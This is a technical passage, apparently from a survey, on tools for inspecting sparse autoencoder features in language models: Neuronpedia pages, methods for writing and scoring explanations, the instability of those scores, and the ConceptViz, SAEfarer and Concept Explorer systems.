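The promoted tokens include "how" (0.80), "discrepancies" (0.69), "something" (0.68) and "inconsistencies" (0.66), all of which could easily follow "notice". They also include the fragments "lessly" and "cules", which have no obvious connection to that word. The suppressed tokens, such as "prep" (−0.77) and "negotiator" (−0.74), form no clear pattern.

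These numbers apply to an activation of 1. If the activation is 2, the feature adds 1.6 to the score for "how", which makes "how" about five times as likely relative to a token whose score doesn't change. But the calculation ignores the final rescaling and, like the logit lens, the remaining layers. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that frequent words often have long vectors in the unembedding matrix, so they can rank highly for reasons that have little to do with the feature.

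This feature's activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.027%. Neuronpedia measured it on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from a collection of web pages. That is about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 850 of them.

The largest part of a feature page holds the top-activating examples. Neuronpedia colors each token by how strongly the feature activates on it, so a reader can see which words the feature responds to as well as what the passage is about. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrated this kind of display with a feature for idioms, using shades of blue to mark "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "socks" in "knock their socks off".

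Users can also type new text and see the feature's activation on every token, which would help them choose between the three explanations of the "notice" feature. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation is right, the feature should be active on "She realized the door was open". If the feature responds only to forms of "notice", it should be inactive there. Testing "The landlord gave two weeks' notice" would show whether the feature also responds to the noun.

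The page also has a steering control. If steering made the model write "how" and "something" more often, that would at least show that the later layers did not cancel the effect in the promoted list.

### When the parts of a page disagree

The evidence on some pages is consistent. For example, the Neuronpedia page for one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, has two explanations that both mention dashboards. All ten promoted tokens are forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with values up to 2.17, and the density is only 0.003%.

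Feature 2507 in Bloom's autoencoder is more puzzling. Its two explanations on Neuronpedia, neither of which has a score, describe names of individuals and mentions of historical figures, but nine of the ten promoted tokens contain a closing bracket. The feature may be most active on names inside brackets, where a closing bracket would soon follow. Typing the same name with and without brackets would quickly test this.

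One Neuronpedia page covers a feature in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. The feature's explanation is about understanding or explaining meanings. The tokens the feature promotes are mostly symbols such as "°" and "£", along with the fragments "ense" and "enses". The page also lists the coordinates, which it calls neurons, that contribute most to the feature's direction. The largest contributes only 1.2% of the total weight, so no single coordinate could represent the feature on its own.

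### How language models write the explanations

OpenAI's 2023 method gives an explainer model passages as lists of tokens, each with its activation, and the model writes a short description of what the active tokens have in common. Neuronpedia's modified version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also gives the model the top promoted tokens and instructions to omit filler such as "phrases related to". The resulting descriptions include "Legal citations" and "Mathematical notation", but also "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness".

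A newer method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the model 24 tokens around each maximum, the token with the maximum, and the ten most promoted tokens. It relies on a more capable model to need fewer instructions, but this doesn't always work. For one feature of Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was supposed to write between 3 and 20 words, but Neuronpedia stored several hundred words of the model's reasoning, ending with "Let's reconsider".

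Two models can also describe different aspects of the same evidence. For a feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* lists "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. Both appear next to a passage about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Gemini apparently described a piece of a word, and GPT the subject of the text. The passage alone doesn't show which is correct, but a user could test them by typing "con" into a sentence about cooking and checking whether the feature activates.

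The explanations also depend on the text collection and the instructions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained only on Python code. Existing methods produced explanations such as "snippets of code", which would fit almost any part of that model. Instructions written for Python produced more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". The team also had to simplify the sample code, because comments and variable names contained words the model had never learned.

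The standard page design didn't fit this model either, because its neurons' positive and negative activations both carry meaning. One neuron is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted". The new pages show both sets of examples side by side, each with its own explanation. A single short description also works poorly for polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) explains them with several language-model agents, the first of which drafts broad explanations from strongly activating passages.

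### What a score measures

OpenAI scored explanations by simulation. A second language model reads only the explanation and a passage and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

If the "notice" feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the words of "I did not notice it", a prediction of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 2 has a correlation of 0.94 with them. If a vaguer explanation leads the model to predict 6 for both "notice" and "it", the correlation falls to 0.61. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, well under 1% of them. Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features* describes scores of up to 100, and users can click a score to see how a model arrived at it.

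Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline and introduced five other ways to score explanations. In detection, the scoring model predicts only whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is active on the tokens marked in a passage. Researchers often report these scores as an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

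A high detection score shows that an explanation separates the active passages in the test from the inactive ones. The strength of this evidence depends on which inactive passages the test uses. If a feature responds only to Berkeley, the explanation "places in California" may still get a nearly perfect score against random passages, because few of them mention California. Including inactive passages about Los Angeles would reveal the mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss tests for "descriptive collision", where the same explanation fits unrelated features.

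The score also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, steer the sentiment of the model's writing, or be part of how the model judges sentiment, and that each claim needs its own test. *From Input to Output* (2026) used an AI agent to refine explanations of features' activations and effects. At layer 0, the refined explanations scored 0.96 both for covering the feature's activations and for rejecting near misses. The score for describing effects on the output rose from 0.23 before refinement to roughly 0.7 afterward. Many features in this layer respond to pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, which are easy to recognize in the input even when the features' effects are hard to describe.

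### How much the scores change

The same feature can get a very different score when researchers repeat the procedure. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using about 250 features per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means the variation is mostly noise. They regard values below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

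| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation changed its simulation and detection scores little, but choosing new passages from the same collection changed them a lot. For both methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one set of passages overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

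A score can change between collections for good reasons, since a feature for legal terms may never be active in program code. But the rankings by simulation also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. This instability was not visible in the averages, and Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections.

These correlations could be low even if each score changes only a little, because a little noise can reorder the features if most are about equally easy to explain. The test passages were also only 32 tokens long, and the study measured whether scores are consistent, not whether they are correct. Still, someone who picks the ten best-scoring features for further study is probably picking them largely by luck. Comparisons between kinds of sparse autoencoder have the same problem, because the autoencoder's design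 accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any of the scores.

### Why top-activating examples can mislead

Scores can reveal a poor explanation, but a person reading a feature page usually forms an opinion from the top examples first. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that top examples can mislead. In their study, BERT's neuron 221 seemed to represent song meanings, dates or objects in pockets, depending on where the sentences came from.

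They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT-base and kept the final layer's vector at the marker that opens each input. A "neuron" here means one of that vector's 768 numbers, not a feed-forward neuron. For each neuron or random direction, they ranked the sentences by activation and took the top ten from one collection. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. The annotators judged sets for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 sets of random sentences.

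The patterns changed with the collection partly because the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, separate enough that a simple classifier could distinguish most of them. The top sentences from Quora and from novels therefore come from different regions, and often have different levels of activation. BERT also places similar sentences near each other, so each collection tends to produce its own pattern.

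The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since the number they reported ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction, depending on the annotator. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others also supplied 48% of all top activations, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked beyond the top ten. They divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether particular tokens became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed a consistent trend in all four collections, though this is still far more than chance would produce across four. Some directions therefore have a stable meaning, but top examples from one collection are a poor way to find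 them.

The result doesn't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some activation value for every sentence, while the "notice" feature is inactive on 99.97% of tokens. The top ten examples would cover more than 1% of the tokens on which it was active, and they at least show something the feature separates from nearly all other text.

A denser feature is harder to judge. Neuronpedia has a page for a Gemma 2 9B feature whose explanation mentions San Francisco and its landmarks. The feature is active on 1.517% of tokens, or one in 66, and no general collection of text refers to San Francisco that often. It promotes tokens such as "California", "Berkeley" and "Yosemite" and suppresses others such as "Kansas" and "Wichita", which suggests a broader meaning. Even references to California probably can't account for most of the roughly 47,700 tokens on which it is active. Ten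 top examples would cover about 0.02% of those tokens, and the explanation may describe only the strongest activations.

### Weaker examples and new text

A simple remedy is to show weaker activations too. A similar display from Stanford NLP describes one concept as names and categories related to sports figures, entertainers and notable events. One of its groups of sampled passages, "Subsample Interval 5", includes a breeze from a gentle fan, a Python script that downloads a Wikipedia page, and the taxation of capital gains. None of these obviously fits the description, and a reader shown only the top examples would not see them.

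Researchers can also give the explaining model a wider sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent procedure in which that model receives up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. A different model then tests the explanation on separate articles, with up to 50 active examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones. A harder test uses up to 50 passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the Berkeley feature, these might well be passages about Los Angeles.

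Using varied text also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that predict a particular next token, using the Pile because it combines many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in a specific context, such as ordinary prose, because its top examples might then all come from one dataset.

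Neuronpedia also lets users test a feature live by typing in new text. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a Platform to Accelerate Research* acknowledges that top examples can mislead and calls these tests a crucial part of checking one's understanding. It also describes them as only a weak form of adversarial testing, since users have to think of the difficult cases themselves. Someone who believes a feature responds to San Francisco will naturally type sentences about San Francisco and may never try one about taxes.

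### What a single page leaves out

A feature page covers relations between features only briefly. It lists the features with the most similar directions, and a separate community tool can place two pages side by side. But similar directions don't show which features tend to be active together, or which features in earlier layers cause this one to become active. A user studying the "notice" feature might not learn whether the model has another for the noun. Attribution graphs and maps of features provide some of this context.

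On Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page, users can find a feature by entering its number, searching the explanations, or running a text through the model to see which features are most active. They can also browse, but viewing 50 million pages at one minute each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work.

Searching explanations can miss a feature if its explanations describe it poorly. Someone interested in how GPT-2 tracks brackets would probably not find feature 2507 this way, because both of its explanations are about people. Running a sentence with brackets through the model is more promising because it doesn't depend on the wording of an explanation, but the user still has to suspect that such a feature exists and choose a sentence that activates it.

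Very common features can also crowd out more specific ones in a list of the most active features. Neuronpedia's search by token for Bloom's autoencoder has a density threshold, which is set to 0.75% in one copy of the page. If the search hides features above this threshold, it would hide feature 2507, whose density is 1.649%.

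## ConceptViz and SAEfarer: finding features by concept or by model error

People who open a feature browser usually have a question in mind, such as which features respond to superheroes or why a classifier keeps making the same mistake. ConceptViz, from Zhejiang University, lets the user describe a concept in their own words and finds features whose explanations resemble it. SAEfarer, from Capital One and Northeastern University, finds features that are active on the texts a classifier gets wrong. Both let the user skip nearly all of the features, which helps only if the search finds the relevant ones.

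### Searching 26 layers for one concept

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. It takes one autoencoder per layer, each with 16,384 features, so a query covers 425,984 features. Neuronpedia supplies the sample passages, along with explanations written by GPT-4o mini.

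An OpenAI embedding model turns the query and every explanation into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and ConceptViz compares them by cosine similarity. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search for "superhero" can find an explanation about comic-book characters even if the two share no words. GPT-4o suggests a more precise query, and a chart of how similar the 2,000 closest explanations are to the query helps the user choose between the original wording and the suggested one.

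The user then needs to pick a layer. ConceptViz takes the *K* explanations closest to the query, counts how many come from each layer, and ranks the layers by that count. It does this for *K* = 10, 100 and 1,000 and averages the three ranks:

$$\text{AvgRank}(\text{layer})=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{K\in\{10,\,100,\,1000\}}\text{Rank}_K(\text{layer})$$

Suppose a model has only three layers, and they supply these numbers of matches:

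| Layer | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 300 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| B | 3 | 45 | 360 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 2 | 25 | 340 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |

ConceptViz would recommend layer B, although layer A has the most features among the closest matches. The average favors layers that have many features among both near-exact and loosely related matches.

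With 26 layers, the ranking for *K* = 10 is crude. At least 16 layers must have no match in the top ten, so a single extra match can lift a layer above most of the others. The score also counts descriptions but doesn't measure how well a layer represents the concept, so a layer with one excellent superhero feature could rank below one with a dozen features that respond to fragments such as "super". Users can still open any layer.

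### A map of explanations and a check on them

When a user opens a layer, ConceptViz shows a map of its features, made by applying UMAP to the vectors of their explanations. The map doesn't use the features' own directions in the model, so two features with nearly the same description appear side by side even if their directions are perpendicular. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that UMAP can also misrepresent which points are neighbors.

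A red pin marks the query, and the best matches appear in blue. Zooming in divides the map into 10, then 30, then 90 clusters. Smaller clusters keep roughly the hue of the larger cluster they belong to, so that users don't lose their place. Each cluster's label consists of the five words with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{uses of the word in the cluster}}{\text{all words in the cluster}}\times\log\frac{\text{number of clusters}}{\text{clusters that contain the word}}$$

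If "soil" makes up 5% of the words in one cluster and occurs in 3 of 30 clusters, its value is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. If "references" makes up 10% of the words but occurs in all 30 clusters, its value is 0. This weighting keeps the stock phrases of automated explanations out of the labels. According to the ConceptViz user guide, users who find the map confusing can open a sidebar that lists the features by similarity to the query.

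The most original part of the system is the activation-similarity matrix, which compares a feature's explanation with sample texts. ConceptViz draws these texts from across the feature's full activation range. It ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar their embeddings are to the explanation's. It then plots each text as a point, with similarity rank on the horizontal axis and activation rank on the vertical axis.

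If the explanation is good, the texts closest to it in meaning should also activate the feature most, and the points should lie near the diagonal. A point in the upper left has high activation but low similarity, so the feature may respond to something the explanation leaves out. Texts in the lower right fit the explanation but barely activate the feature, which suggests the explanation is too broad. Selecting a group of points shows which tokens activated the feature most in those texts.

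An explanation can be correct even when a point is far from the diagonal, because the embedding summarizes a whole sentence while a feature may respond to one word. In the sentence "The mayor, who keeps a plant on the desk, opened the budget meeting", a feature for plants could be strongly active, and the explanation "references to plants" would be correct. But the sentence is mostly about local government, so its similarity to the explanation would be low. The user has to read the text to tell whether the explanation is wrong.

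### The factory in the plant feature

In one of the two case studies by Li and colleagues, a user searches for "plant". GPT-4o suggests "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", which the user accepts. The closest matches are concentrated in the early layers, so the user opens layer 4 and zooms in from a scientific region of the map to a group of environmental features. One of these, feature 983, has the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tokens it promotes include "plant", "plants" and "planted".

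Most of the sample texts fit the explanation, but one point in the matrix, with high activation and low similarity, represents a text in which "plant" means a factory. The user would not have expected this from the explanation or from the revised query, which had narrowed the search to agriculture. A list of top-activating examples might also have included the factory text, but the user would have had to notice it among many normal ones.

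The user then types other texts containing "plant", and the results suggest that the feature mainly recognizes the word. Next, the user steers the model as it continues a sentence about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. Strengthening the feature produces more plants and botanical vocabulary, while suppressing it shifts the text toward the surroundings and the visitor's emotions. Li and colleagues conclude that the feature is related to both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning.

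The evidence that the feature responds to the word "plant" is stronger than the evidence that it represents the botanical meaning. All the typed texts described in the paper contained "plant", so they can't show whether the feature also responds to plants under other names. A sentence about ferns and mosses would test this. The steering prompt is also set in a garden, where "plant" nearly always has its botanical sense. A prompt about a car company closing one of its sites would be a better test. If strengthening the feature made the model write about flowers there, the botanical effect would come from the feature rather than the prompt.

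### Superman, Harry Potter and Hercules

The other case study starts with a search for "superhero" in layer 11. The closest match is feature 6610, whose explanation mentions superhero characters and their narratives. It activates strongly on superhero names. When the user strengthens it and asks the model to complete "My favorite hero is", the model names characters such as Dr. Strange. At lower strengths, the answers are more general.

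The user next selects the tokens "Superman" and "Batman" and searches for other features that are active on them. This search uses activations rather than explanations, so it can find features that the original query missed. Some results look accidental, such as feature 12945, whose top examples cover many unrelated subjects. But feature 9638 lies close to 6610 on the map, and the tokens that activate it most relate to films about heroes. It is active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese literature.

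Li and colleagues conclude that feature 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises, while feature 6610 represents heroes in general. Their tests fit the claim about 9638 well, although testing a few more names would make it safer. The tests they report for 6610 used superheroes, so it could just as well be a feature for comic-book characters. If it represents heroes in general, it should also be active on Hercules.

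### When a steering test fails

Steering is ConceptViz's strongest kind of evidence, but it works better on some features than others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) samples 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using autoencoders of the same size as those in ConceptViz. An input score measures how many of the tokens that most activate a feature are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. An output score measures how much steering with the feature makes those promoted tokens more likely after the neutral words "In my experience,".

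In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both. The users in the two case studies chose layers 4 and 11, both in the first half of Gemma 2 2B.

One feature from layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". The feature detects the word "primary", and later layers use that information to predict the next word. A ConceptViz user who saw the steering results might wrongly reject this explanation and decide that the feature is about schools. A failed steering test in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against an explanation of what activates the feature.

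### Twelve students and one million features

Li and colleagues presented ConceptViz at the IEEE VIS conference in November 2025, along with a study of 12 computer science students. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept they chose.

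Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for wanting to use the system again. The steering view got 4.58, although one student said users sometimes needed several attempts to learn anything from it. The same student found that relevant and irrelevant features were not always well separated on the map.

These ratings show that students with some background liked ConceptViz. The study had no comparison tool, so the ratings don't show that ConceptViz works better than the search box on Neuronpedia, which uses the same explanations. Li and colleagues report only opinions, not whether the features students chose for "negative emotions" were good ones. They acknowledge that beginners might have more trouble and that guided tasks are simpler than real research.

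They had tested the full system on 16,384 features per layer. The search and display stayed smooth with up to one million features, and the main burden of going further is computing the UMAP map in advance. One million is about 2% of the features on Neuronpedia, but a user interested in a single model may not need more.

### How good is a search by explanation?

ConceptViz can find a feature quickly only if the feature's explanation describes it well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well Neuronpedia explanations describe Gemma Scope features. For each of 500 explanations per layer, a language model wrote texts that express the concept described. The test also included texts without the concept, some of which used a related word in a different sense, like the factory in the plant example. Wu and colleagues then measured whether the explained feature was more active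 on the texts that express the concept.

Features chosen by their explanations had an average AUC of 0.735 in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.755 in another (0.5 is chance). Wu and colleagues also selected features without using the explanations, by picking whichever one best separated 144 labeled training texts. These features scored 0.924 and 0.911 on the test texts. The autoencoder therefore often contained a much better detector for the concept than a search by explanation would have found.

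The advantage of labeled examples may be smaller on natural text. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.909 and 0.931, which suggests that the texts with the concept were easy to recognize from their vocabulary. ConceptViz users also don't have to accept the first match. They might see from the matrix that its explanation is poor, but they can't use the matrix to find the better feature. Wu and colleagues say that Neuronpedia's explanations tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so a search for "irony" will probably do worse than one for "plant".

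A feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model well. In the same benchmark, features chosen with labeled texts steered no better than those chosen by explanation, averaging 0.157 and 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B by discarding features with low output scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success with labeled data. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens elsewhere, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on the output score. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, though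 not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt.

Leaving out the check on the output score made only a modest difference. But Jørgensen and Hansen compared their best matches with 100 random Neuronpedia features, so part of the improvement comes from dropping features that match no topic well. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, including concepts that may have no good feature.

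Labeled examples can also show that a concept needs more than one feature. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) studies an image generator, using a program to outline the object in each picture. The method ranks features by how much more active they are inside the outlines of one kind of object than of others. It then looks for the smallest set, up to 64 features, with which a simple classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with all of them. ConceptViz users test features one at a time, so they could reject a feature that covers only part of a concept, even if several features together would cover all of it.

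### Ranking features by a classifier's mistakes

SAEfarer looks for features associated with a classifier's correct or incorrect decisions, so the user doesn't need to name a concept. A workshop paper, *SAEfarer*, introduced it as an open-source prototype. The full paper, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), explains the rankings and adds a small evaluation.

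Kerrigan and colleagues' main example is a version of BERT that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers, with 6,144 features, exactly eight of which can be active on each token. They count an article as activating a feature if the feature is active on at least one of the article's tokens.

For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix from all the articles that activate it, a table that counts the articles with each combination of true and predicted label. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by the percentage of their articles with that combination. Either choice can be "Any", which covers all the labels, or "Different", which covers every label except the one selected for the other choice.

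Suppose a feature is active in 200 articles. The classifier labels 180 of them Business, of which 140 really are Business, 30 are Sci/Tech and 10 are World. The other 20 are Sci/Tech articles that it labels correctly. The feature then gets these values:

| Predicted label | True label | What the ranking measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech articles mistaken for Business | 15% |
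| Business | Different | All articles wrongly labeled Business | 20% |
| Business | Any | All articles labeled Business | 90% |
| Any | Sci/Tech | All articles that are really Sci/Tech | 25% |
| Any | Different | All errors | 20% |

Each percentage is a share of all 200 articles, so it can hide a high error rate in one category. The feature is active in 50 Sci/Tech articles, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 60%. The ranking for this mistake shows only 15%, because most of the feature's articles are about business and the classifier classifies those well. The user would see the problem in the confusion matrix, but only after opening the feature.

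SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook. One tab lists the ranked features with their error rates, how often they are active, and their top example. Another shows a single feature in detail, with its example passages, its confusion matrix, and a box for testing new text. Another chart groups the articles by how strongly they activate the feature and shows the average probability that the classifier gives each label. A feature is a more promising lead if the probability of Business rises steadily with the activation than if it stays flat.

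### From hostages to the Space Shuttle

Many of the features that Kerrigan and colleagues show are ones one would hope to find in a news classifier, such as features for sports statistics, the first number in a score, Nintendo consoles, hostages, and emotions about finance and the economy. The classifier assigns a high probability of Sports to articles with the sports statistics feature at every level of activation. Another feature is associated with Sci/Tech articles that the classifier mistakes for Business.

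One feature is most active on text about nuclear weapons. Five of its six top examples are World articles that the classifier labels correctly. The sixth is a Business article that the classifier mislabels as World. It describes people using something "as weapons", and the classifier may have taken this figure of speech literally. Replacing "weapons" with "tools" and rerunning the classifier would quickly test this.

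At lower activations, the same feature responds to troops, threats and international conflict in general. A feature for the Space Shuttle also becomes less specific. Its weaker examples include a space probe and the word "shuttled" in an article that isn't about space. SAEfarer's rankings count all these articles equally because they depend only on whether a feature is active. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to strong activations.

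### What a high error rate can show

A feature can also have a high error rate by chance. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of articles, and 1,000 features are each active in only ten. Even if none of these features is related to the errors, about 70 of them will have error rates of 30% or more. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so users can ignore the rarest ones, but it doesn't show a margin of error for the error rates.

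*CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of related errors, deals with noise by ranking groups higher when their members share the same wrong label and are similar to one another. In SAEfarer, this ranking would put a feature whose errors are nearly all Sci/Tech articles mistaken for Business above one whose errors are spread over all the labels.

The labels in the data may be wrong. In a pilot study with five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability, some found features with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was at fault. Participants often asked to see the whole article. A fragment pasted into the test box could also produce different activations from the original, because the surrounding text was missing.

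The students rated SAEfarer at 79 on the System Usability Scale, well above the benchmark of 68. Some students doubted the quality of the autoencoder because several features had no clear meaning. Neither SAEfarer nor ConceptViz was compared with another tool.

A comparison with simpler methods would be useful here, because they might find the same problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for detecting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without them achieved similar results. A list of words that are unusually common in misclassified articles would probably include "Nintendo" if it caused errors. The list would be less likely to reveal a feature such as emotions about finance, which many different words can express.

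There is some evidence that features help with related tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, 2025) uses them to propose what in a set of texts predicts a label, such as what in congressional speeches predicts the speaker's party. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives. But it looks for patterns in the texts, while SAEfarer is meant to explain a classifier's behavior.

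Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that correlation isn't enough for that purpose. Steering could show whether a feature that accompanies the mistakes also causes them, but SAEfarer, unlike ConceptViz, has no view for steering.

### Features that neither search would find

Arad and colleagues found a feature in layer 22 that makes the model write about hair and has an output score of 0.81. Its input score is 0, so none of the tokens that activate it most are among the words for hair that it promotes. An explanation based on the activating text might not mention hair, and a ConceptViz search for "hair" would then miss one of the best features for steering toward that topic. Including the promoted tokens in the search would fix this. Searching for features active on the same token wouldn't help, because this feature isn't active on the word "hair".

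SAEfarer's rankings don't use feature explanations, so a bad explanation wouldn't affect them. But SAEfarer needs a model with a fixed set of answers and texts with correct labels. A chatbot's replies have no such labels unless someone adds them, for example by marking each reply as true or false. The choice of labels then determines which mistakes the rankings can reveal.

Some errors can't be traced to a single feature. Suppose two features are each active in 100 articles, and the classifier is wrong only on the ten articles where both are active. Each feature has an unremarkable error rate of 10%, but the combination has an error rate of 100%. One student in the pilot study asked for a way to find such combinations. The classifier might also fail because a feature that should have been active was not, but SAEfarer's rankings only cover the articles where a feature is active.

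Both systems also require the user to know roughly what to look for, either a concept or a type of mistake. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* argues that searching for chosen concepts makes unexpected ones hard to discover in a large collection. The user in the superhero example found Gemma's distinction between film heroes and mythical ones only by following a neighboring feature on the map.

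## Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer: mapping feature collections

Someone with no particular concept or error in mind may want to know what a collection of features contains. The natural display is a map, with a dot for every feature and related features close together. Two recent systems, Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer, differ in which features they show on the map.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, by Wilson Marcílio-Jr and Danilo Eler, presents Concept Explorer (March 2026), which maps all the features of a sparse autoencoder so that users can find concepts they didn't think to search for. Yan and colleagues built SAE Semantic Explorer (November 2025), which shows only the features that match a list of concepts. They question whether a picture of every feature would be meaningful, since many features are polysemantic or low quality.

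*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an October 2025 article by Hussein, Raval and colleagues from Google's PAIR group, had already presented a simple map of a whole collection, using UMAP to place 16,384 Gemma Scope features on a plane. Colors mark clusters, a language model wrote the cluster labels, and users can search the map or hover over a dot to read its label. Hussein and colleagues noticed that many of the features concern programming, which they think reflects the training data. It could also mean that the autoencoder divided code more finely than other subjects. A map this large needs a level of detail between the full view and individual features.

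### How HUMAP builds its levels

Concept Explorer gets its intermediate levels from HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP. Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), in *HUMAP*, start with the full set of points as the lowest level and link each point to its nearest neighbors. The strength of the link from point *i* to point *j* is

$$p_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between the points, *ρ* is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbor, and *σ* adjusts for how tightly packed the neighborhood is. The nearest neighbor always gets a strength of 1.

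HUMAP then takes random walks along the links. The probability of each step is the link's strength divided by the total strength of the point's links. Suppose a point has neighbors at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and *σ* is 1. The strengths are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so a walk has a 67% chance of moving to the nearest neighbor and chances of 24% and 9% of moving to the others. HUMAP starts ten walks of ten steps from every point. The points where the most walks end become landmarks, which form the next level up. The user chooses the number of landmarks.

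To arrange the landmarks, HUMAP measures how similar they are. It starts more walks from the other points and gives each landmark the set of points whose walks reach it. The similarity of two landmarks is the number of points their sets share, divided by the size of the largest set on that level. If one set contains *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, another contains *c*, *d* and *e*, and the largest set has five points, the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. HUMAP uses 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 as the distance between the two landmarks. It can repeat the procedure to build a smaller level above.

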